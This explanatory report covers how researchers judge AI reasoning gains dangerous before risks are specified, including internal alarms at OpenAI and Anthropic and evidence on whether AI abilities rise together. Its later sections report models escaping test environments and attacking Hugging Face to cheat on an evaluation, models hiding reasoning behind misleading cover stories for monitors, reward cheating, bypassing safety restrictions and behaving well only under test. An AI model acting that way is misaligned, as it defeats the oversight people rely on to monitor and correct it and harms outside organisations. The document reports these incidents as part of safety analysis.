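# Why researchers may judge a new AI reasoning capability dangerous before its risks are specified

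## What does it mean to call a capability dangerous before its risks are specified?

In AI safety research, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm. The usual examples combine an ability with a specific harm, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. But researchers sometimes worry when a system gets better at reasoning in general, before they can say who would be harmed or how. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI, took roughly this position in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He expected further progress in training to bring "further transformative capabilities" and wrote that he did not know what they would be. He still proposed that developers agree on limits until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI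 chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that he did not specify where the first limit should lie.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers build these systems in two main phases. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so as to get better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. To track progress, developers measure the model's predictions on text that they kept out of training. For a text of N tokens the measure is

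log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Another name for it is cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model, measured on OpenAI's internal code. If those figures use natural logarithms and count per token, the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) went from about 37% to about 47%.

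A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet reason reliably at length. The developer therefore gives it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and lets it write out intermediate steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the scoring as a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the steps themselves. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that models trained this way still begin to check and correct their own work, without being explicitly trained to. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, which people or monitoring software can read. A reasoning model is one trained to work through such steps before it answers or acts.

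More computing time per answer makes a reasoning model stronger, partly because a longer chain of thought gives it room to split up a problem and abandon bad guesses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes how the extra computing can also be used for many separate attempts, with the system taking the most common answer or letting a second model, a verifier, choose. The gain is large when a checker can reliably recognise success. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will solve it at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time.

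*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats computation while a model is in use as roughly interchangeable with computation during training, at least for hard reasoning tasks. This matters for measuring what a model can do, since the same trained model may fail a task when given little computation and pass it when given a lot.

### Capability, behaviour, threat model, risk

A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it to, whether or not it normally does. Behaviour is what the model actually does. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code changes its behaviour, but the model may still be able to write that code for anyone who gets round the refusal.

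To find out the most a model can do, researchers try better prompts, add tools, or train the model further, a process they call elicitation. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside groups built extra software around some models and drew out greater hacking ability than tests before release had measured. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well in the test but differently in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

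A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Nobody could defend such a figure without a threat model, because it depends not only on the capability but also on who has access, what else they would need and how good the defences are.

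An unspecified risk is a possible harm for which nobody has yet written a threat model. Calling a capability dangerous before its risks are specified means claiming that some of the things a model or people could do with it are likely enough and bad enough to matter, although no one can yet describe them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) makes a claim of this form when it defines "frontier AI models" as highly capable general models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. The definition uses "could" rather than "do" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model has those capabilities.

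### From a worry to a test

A vague worry becomes specific by degrees. The ability to find flaws in software has gone through all of them.

First, a general score rises. When Anthropic, another large developer, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported in an accompanying document "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over its previous best model. Log-perplexity is an even more general score. Pachocki concedes that it does not correspond to any task people care about and does not reflect the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning at all. Someone who had only such a number would know that the model had improved but would have no particular reason to think about software flaws.

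An observer may then notice a particular ability and can ask for a demonstration of it, but has not yet described any harm. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Other systems had already shown some of this ability. Bengio and colleagues recount that Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine, and that in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some real ones. Both were defensive projects.

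The next step is to describe a route from the ability to a harm, and with software flaws this takes some care, because the people who repair programs want to find flaws just as much as the people who attack them. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated flaw-finding could in the end favour defence, provided defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A threat model has to explain why that fails in some particular case. Suppose a criminal group points a model at a program that many hospitals run. The model finds a flaw unknown to the program's maker and writes code that exploits it, and the group enters hospital networks before the maker can issue a repair, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Put like this, the worry can be argued with. How quickly do hospitals install repairs? Could the group have found or bought the flaw without the model? Does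 the model hold up over a long operation? (Bengio and colleagues describe systems that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an attack and could not recover from simple errors.)

Developers also describe such routes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety rules, quotes one developer's scenario of a complete break-in to a fully patched network that uses multi-factor login. Known flaws are of little use against such a network, so an attacker who wants to get in through the software needs a new one. A model skilled at finding flaws would help the attacker find it.

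The last step is a test with a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, starts with threat modelling, which identifies the level of ability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's power to do severe harm, compared with existing tools. Researchers then design evaluations that show when a model is getting close to that level. A capability threshold is such a level, fixed in advance, at which a developer's published rules, called a safety framework, call for more safeguards. In the hospital case, the threshold might be the ability to break into a simulated hospital network from start to finish without human help.

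A developer could judge the same AI system to be above a danger threshold or far below it, depending on the test. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had to keep making its cyber tests harder since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to contest puzzles to simulated attacks with many steps. Its evaluators recall that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when they directed it to attack and gave it network access.

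Results of this kind can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The thresholds measure ability, although people's underlying concern is harm. Koessler and colleagues agree that limits stated directly as risk would be more principled, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk limits to help set them, because ability is much easier to measure than risk.

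People do not always go through these steps in order. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits to threat modelling in advance whenever it expects a model to significantly exceed current frontier capabilities. An expected general gain in capability is then enough on its own to start the search for ways the model could cause harm.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

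Decision theorists also use "risk" in a narrower sense, for a situation in which the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Aviation comes fairly close. Koessler and colleagues report that, under US rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

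Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for an AI limit in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The harm is clear enough, but estimates of AI risk are, in their words, "still highly unreliable". Several developers faced this kind of uncertainty in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developers released models with extra safeguards because, even after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons.

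Unawareness means having an incomplete list of possible outcomes. Pachocki, for example, expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 but cannot name them, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

The difference shows up when one tries to add up the expected harm of a decision:

expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Expected loss is the sum of p × L over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and L is the loss it would bring. One can calculate this total if the probabilities are known. If they are known only as ranges, or are disputed, the total is a range too. Someone who is unaware of some outcomes leaves out terms without knowing how many. One can add a term for "something we have not thought of", but its loss would be close to a guess, and it gives a safety team nothing specific to guard against.

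Describing a route to harm adds a term to the estimate of expected harm. A test then helps with one part of that term's probability, whether the model can do what the route requires, but not with whether anyone would try it or whether the defences would hold. So even a well-specified AI risk usually remains what decision theorists call uncertainty, because its probability isn't known. AI researchers mostly use "risk" more broadly, to mean probability and severity together.

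### False alarms, misses and the people involved

A research team can err by warning of a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or by failing to warn of one that does (a miss). If it requires less evidence before warning, it will have fewer misses but more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues call governments' version of this problem an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. When the risk is unspecified, it is also hard to tell afterwards which error someone made. A warning that names no harm and no date never clearly turns out false, and if safeguards follow and nothing bad happens, either there was no danger or the safeguards worked.

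The researchers who train a model are usually the first to see a general gain in capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after seeing early results on reasoning models, wondering how to alert people to them. A company's safety team elicits and tests capabilities, writes threat models and recommends safeguards. Executives decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, and the board oversees the executives.

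Outside evaluators, such as the AI Security Institute, test models independently of the developer. Anderljung and colleagues want such scrutiny to make risk assessments more rigorous and companies answerable to the public. But evaluators depend on what a developer lets them see, and the developer's own staff may use a model before its public release or without one. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know particularly little about models during this internal deployment. So when a general score first rises, the people who could raise an alarm may all work for the company that trained the model.

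## What alarms of this kind have been raised inside AI companies?

The best-known alarm, about an AI system called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), is also one of the worst documented. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days, after more than 700 employees had threatened to quit. That same week a news report linked his removal to Q*, which some staff reportedly thought could lead to something that threatened humanity. Several warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in 2026 are better documented. Some of them were about whether anyone was properly watching the models, which is an easier problem to act on.

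### The Q* letter

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery shortly before the CEO was dismissed. One person said that the system could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources, though only at the level of grade-school pupils.

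Researchers cared about school mathematics because a mathematical problem has one right answer, while language models at the time were good at fluent writing, where many different answers will do. A model that reliably finds the right answer may be reasoning, and the same ability might later be useful in scientific research. According to the source, Q*'s results made researchers very optimistic about its future. Researchers had also flagged the work of an "AI scientist" team at OpenAI, which was trying to improve existing models' reasoning so that they could eventually do scientific work.

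If Reuters was right, the staff were worried about how a general ability might develop. Its sources did not specify the safety concerns in the letter. Reuters mentioned the old worry that highly intelligent machines might decide to destroy humanity, but only as background, and did not attribute it to the letter's writers.

Reuters never saw the letter, its writers did not respond to requests for comment, and the agency could not verify what Q* could do. OpenAI declined to comment. One source claimed that the company had acknowledged both the project and the letter in an internal message from Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. A spokesperson said Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter and that research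 progress was not the reason for the dismissal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* recounts this denial, but it also shows how the story grew in retelling, because it says Murati told staff that the letter had led to Altman's dismissal. Reuters had not reported that, and its sources had called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances.

That leaves two anonymous people who said staff wrote to the board and one who said the board received nothing. Both accounts could be true if the letter never reached the directors, but nobody has published evidence for that. The evidence that the project existed is much stronger. Two people familiar with it confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI was applying the algorithm to mathematics, although they doubted it was a breakthrough that justified such alarm.

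Outside researchers were mostly unimpressed. IBTimes UK quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who guessed that Q* was connected to OpenAI's published work on mathematical reasoning and wondered whether better mathematics would do anything beyond making ChatGPT a better code assistant. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought it unlikely that OpenAI's researchers had ideas that nobody else was pursuing. He also saw no evidence that any technology OpenAI was developing was on a path to human-level general intelligence or to "any of the doom scenarios". But even a technique familiar to everyone in the field can matter a great deal once a company puts enough computing power behind it.

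### Why the board dismissed Altman

Better evidence about the dismissal came from a lawsuit in which several of the people involved testified under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded its early years, brought the suit over the company's move away from a purely nonprofit structure.

One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist who had helped remove Altman and then supported his return. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from 1 October 2025, he confirms he sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

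Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. So he had the idea by late 2022, months before the early results on reasoning models that Pachocki recalls from mid-2023. Q* might have added to his concerns but is unlikely to have started them. Q* does not come up in the published pages where lawyers ask about the memo and the dismissal, but the transcript has long gaps, including a jump from page 169 to page 300, so its absence is only weak evidence that it played no part.

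Testimony at the trial in spring 2026 supported the same conclusion. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted Altman out, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Gold and Delouya, in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, list similar complaints from directors and executives. Neither account mentions Q*. When Toner resigned in 2023, she had also written that the directors were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work.

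The testimony dealt with safety mainly as a question of whether people could trust what Altman told them about safety checks. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A lawyer asked her whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

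The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo had a section alleging that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought of the safety review, and in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* a lawyer for OpenAI questions him about this allegation in connection with that model. Sutskever's answers weaken his memo as evidence. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, had not spoken to Kwon, and had relied on Murati for the whole account. He said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony is better evidence on this point because she was describing her own conversation. She did not claim that the model was dangerous, but complained that Altman had given her a false reason for skipping the review meant to determine whether it was.

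Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully, which makes her harder to dismiss as his enemy. It also reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board.

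Altman told the court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy. According to Gold and Delouya, he mostly responded to specific accusations by asking to see the testimony or saying he was not aware of them. Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony* quotes OpenAI's response to Sutskever's deposition, which said that an independent review for the board had fully examined the claims and unanimously found Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, to be the right leaders. The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about OpenAI's founding mission and its money, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati or the board.

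On this evidence, the board dismissed Altman because several people no longer trusted him. Very little supports the popular account that the directors removed him to stop a dangerous AI system.

### From Q* to o1

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on better reasoning under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had earlier been called Q*. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, its first publicly available reasoning model, and press reports identified it as the product of Strawberry. The evidence linking Q* to o1 comes mainly from journalism, but it is consistent with Pachocki's account of early reasoning results in 2023.

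By then OpenAI had a safety framework that rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and acting autonomously. It gave the medium rating for weapons because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it did not judge that the model enabled non-experts to create one. The overall rating was also medium, the highest level at which the framework allowed release.

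Ten months after the reported letter, when people could ask specific questions about a finished system, they found some increase in risk but nothing close to a threat to humanity. That would make the letter a false alarm if its writers were warning about that particular model, o1, but not if they were warning about the more capable models that would follow it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The people who saw a model do school mathematics and expected much more were right about the ability, and Lambert's question about a better code assistant now looks far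 too modest. None of this shows that those people were right about the danger, and readers cannot check what danger the letter described because nobody has published it.

### Emails about monitoring

OpenAI staff sent much plainer warnings in 2026. In late September, The New York Times reported, in an article republished by DT Next, that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees worried that nobody was appropriately monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

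IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that, according to OpenAI, two of its models broke out of their test environments in July and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations to cheat on an evaluation. Reporters at the Times saw the emails themselves, so the emails are better documented than the Q* letter. Parts of the story still rely on unnamed employees, including the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The Times also discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

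The report does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The employees had identified a missing safeguard of the kind meant to catch incidents like the later ones, but a monitor can miss things, and people can respond too late to what it finds. OpenAI added safeguards after the July attack, but its latest model got past them and reached the internet. When the company reviewed its records, it found other instances of unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed.

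Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that the incidents were "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices. If so, the company could fix much of the problem with ordinary diligence. But Kokotajlo added that other companies were not much better, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced systems escaped test environments and attacked other computers. Poor security and stronger models probably both contributed, since a gap in monitoring matters more when the model being tested can find a way out.

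OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. But he said it recognised "a need to move faster", and pointed out that it had slowed some development.

The employees could not point to a specific harm, but that was probably only part of why they got nowhere. Outside security researchers who reported specific flaws also met criticism or delay. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with help from an Anthropic model. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Another group reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT, but the report sat in the official reporting system until one of the group's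 researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

OpenAI did act on at least one internal warning that autumn. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had paused training of its most advanced models, and the Hugging Face attack had set off a worldwide debate. The emails arrived before any of this, when executives had a release date to meet and no incident to weigh against it.

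### Three dismissals

Another alarm was about how much of a model's reasoning people can read. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) noted that the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in its written chain of thought, so researchers were less able to see whether it was hiding something. Tech Brew, citing a report in The Information, quoted one critic who called the technique possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

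A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its procedures. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

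Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking the story about Astra's reasoning and say they had no reason to, since it undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They warn that developers do not yet know how to build and use models safely without being able to monitor them, and that the ability to monitor them is getting worse. They say companies should not adopt designs that reduce it further.

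Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. Korbak says a company official told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specifics or link its decision to METR or Hugging Face.

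In an earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on reducing harm from future AI, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that OpenAI later fired him. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

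Even if OpenAI had good grounds each time, the remaining staff have to guess what is safe to say. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have a grievance, but their claim is plausible. Such fear would discourage vague warnings most, because an employee who only has a bad feeling about a new result has no proven flaw to show people and must rely on colleagues' goodwill.

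### The unreleased models

In an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, two days after OpenAI published Pachocki's proposal for limits on development, Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources say rapid advances in reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

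According to the sources, researchers had seen the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They had also seen models trained by trial and error get better at cheating for reward as they became more capable, and bypass safety restrictions if that brought a higher score. One researcher went further, fearing models that are "actually smarter than us" and can therefore deceive people successfully.

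These observations describe behaviour during tests, and they are far more specific than anything Reuters could report about Q*. Most of a threat model is still missing, such as what a released model would do, to whom, and how often. The sources also disagreed. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, some wanted companies to stop training new models altogether, and others discussed deploying the strongest models only internally.

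The two dozen sources probably don't amount to two dozen independent observations. People who work at the same company may have seen the same test results or heard about them from one another. Axios also spoke to people outside the companies, and readers cannot tell how many of the sources had run the tests themselves. The account is more credible because two competing companies reportedly had the same trouble, and some of their leaders were saying similar things under their own names. Altman called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads the work of making models behave as intended, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

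These alarms are hard to explain as advertising, even though AI companies benefit when people think their models are astonishingly powerful. A company earns nothing from customers on a model it cannot release, and employees who tell a reporter that they expect their executives to choose profit over safety make their employer look bad.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. This reply weakens the idea that companies could solve the problem by not releasing their best models, as does the attack on Hugging Face, which unreleased models carried out.

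The first consequences were political. IBTimes UK reports that Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz said delaying action until the following year was indefensible. It is too early to say whether the alarm was correct.

### How the cases compare

| Alarm | How specific was the worry? | How good is the evidence? | What did the company do? | What happened later? |
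|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* letter, 2023 | A powerful discovery; no known route to harm | Two anonymous sources, one anonymous denial, no published letter | Declined to comment | Reasoning models became far stronger; o1 received a medium rating |
| Skipped safety review, 2023 | A false statement about a required check; no harm alleged | Murati's sworn testimony about her own conversation | Pointed to an independent review that backed Altman | Altman stayed; the court dismissed Musk's wider case |
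| Monitoring emails, 2026 | A missing safeguard in tests of new models | Messages that reporters saw, plus unnamed employees | Kept to the schedule, by the employees' account | Models escaped tests and attacked Hugging Face |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Models that hide reasoning and resist control; harms mostly open | More than two dozen anonymous sources; partly similar public statements | Cited new safety rules and delays | Lawmakers called for action; outcome unknown |

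These cases can't show how often internal alarms prove right. Journalists looked for the monitoring emails because of the Hugging Face attack. If employees sent similar emails about other tests in which nothing went wrong, people outside the company probably never heard of them. The Q* letter, by contrast, became famous because it seemed to explain a dramatic week.

The cases are more useful for showing what makes an alarm usable by the people who receive it. Going by what has been reported of the Q* letter, a director who read it in November 2023 and believed every word would have had few choices between doing nothing and stopping a whole line of research on the evidence of some school mathematics. The employees who wrote about monitoring had no threat model either, as far as the report shows. But they could warn that people were testing systems of uncertain ability with inadequate monitoring,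 without having to predict that a model would attack Hugging Face. An executive who doubted that the models were dangerous could still have agreed to monitor them and accepted some delay.

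## Why would one gain in general reasoning raise many risks at once?

Researchers give three main reasons why a gain in general reasoning, such as a model becoming good at school mathematics, could raise the risks of hacking, weapons and loss of control of AI. Better reasoning may help people with many harmful projects at once, it may make a model harder to control whatever its task, and it may help developers build the next model sooner. These reasons rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

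### The generality argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument about harmful projects goes like this:

1. Projects that could cause severe harm, such as taking over a computer network or making a weapon, require people to plan, solve problems and recover from mistakes.
2. A model that reasons better in general gives more help with that work in most fields, including fields in which nobody has tested it.
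3. For at least some of these projects, a shortage of such skill is what now stops people from succeeding.
4. Therefore a general gain in reasoning makes several kinds of harm more likely, and researchers can know this before they have examined any of them.

The argument holds only if a lack of skill is what stops people from causing harm, an assumption that discussions often leave out. Better advice does little for someone who already has good advice but lacks a laboratory.

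Narrow systems can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it to look for toxic molecules. But people who direct a system to find toxic molecules know roughly what harm could follow. Developers of a general model do not choose its abilities one by one, and they learn what it can do only after building it.

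### Do AI abilities rise together?

A safety team can use a model's better score in mathematics to predict its ability in chemistry only if abilities in the two fields are related. Researchers check for such relationships with a method from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor behind the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as the test-takers.

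His method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. After rescaling, each test contributes one unit of variance, so K tests contribute K units. The general factor's share is

share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)

where λ₁ is the variance captured by the best weighted sum, λ₂ the variance captured by the next best, and so on. For 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code, λ₁ came to about 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. In human intelligence tests the share is usually 40–60%.

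Some of that 90% only reflects when the models were released. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which inflates the general factor, just as testing toddlers and adults together would. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the share fell to 77%.

Other samples give lower figures. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) puts the general factor at 65.6% of the variance, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Using a more varied collection of tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*).

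In one early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These were not independent, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the comprehension and reasoning factors, in a sample of only 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results to the tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a range of tests broad enough to cover human intelligence, and nobody has yet done the same for AI.

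Abilities rise together, though how much depends on the sample. To explain why, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers invest in all of them.

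The generality argument needs something like the deep world, where a gain in one skill spreads to others. Customers do not ask for skill at making weapons, so that skill would lag behind the rest in a purely contingent world, where skills improve only if developers train for them. Epoch AI finds what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in its data. Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at computer tasks that require many actions, and unusually badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit had apparently not spread to every other skill. However, Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 reached the best scores to date in coding, reasoning, vision and life-sciences research. That could mean that the skill did spread or that Anthropic paid for more kinds of training.

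Reasoning models may also be less uniform than earlier models. Krakauer found that on four tests, the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If that holds up, gains from reasoning training spread less evenly than earlier gains from making models bigger. However, the later group contained four models, far too few to settle the question.

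For a safety team, the most relevant question is whether dangerous knowledge follows the general factor, and in one study of 26 chat models it largely did. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each model a general score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the model's answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.81 and 0.86, respectively. The average correlation between ordinary benchmarks was lower, at 0.68, although the comparison is slightly unfair because a composite score is less noisy than any single test.

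Ren and colleagues also measured how well the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Resistance had a mildly negative correlation with general ability, from −0.28 to −0.43. The more capable models contained more knowledge that could help an attacker and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. These models are now old, and developers have since worked hard on safeguards, but the study shows that safeguards did not automatically improve as the models' knowledge increased.

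### Simulated cyberattacks

Answering questions about attacks is much easier than carrying one out. To test something closer to a real attack, the AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

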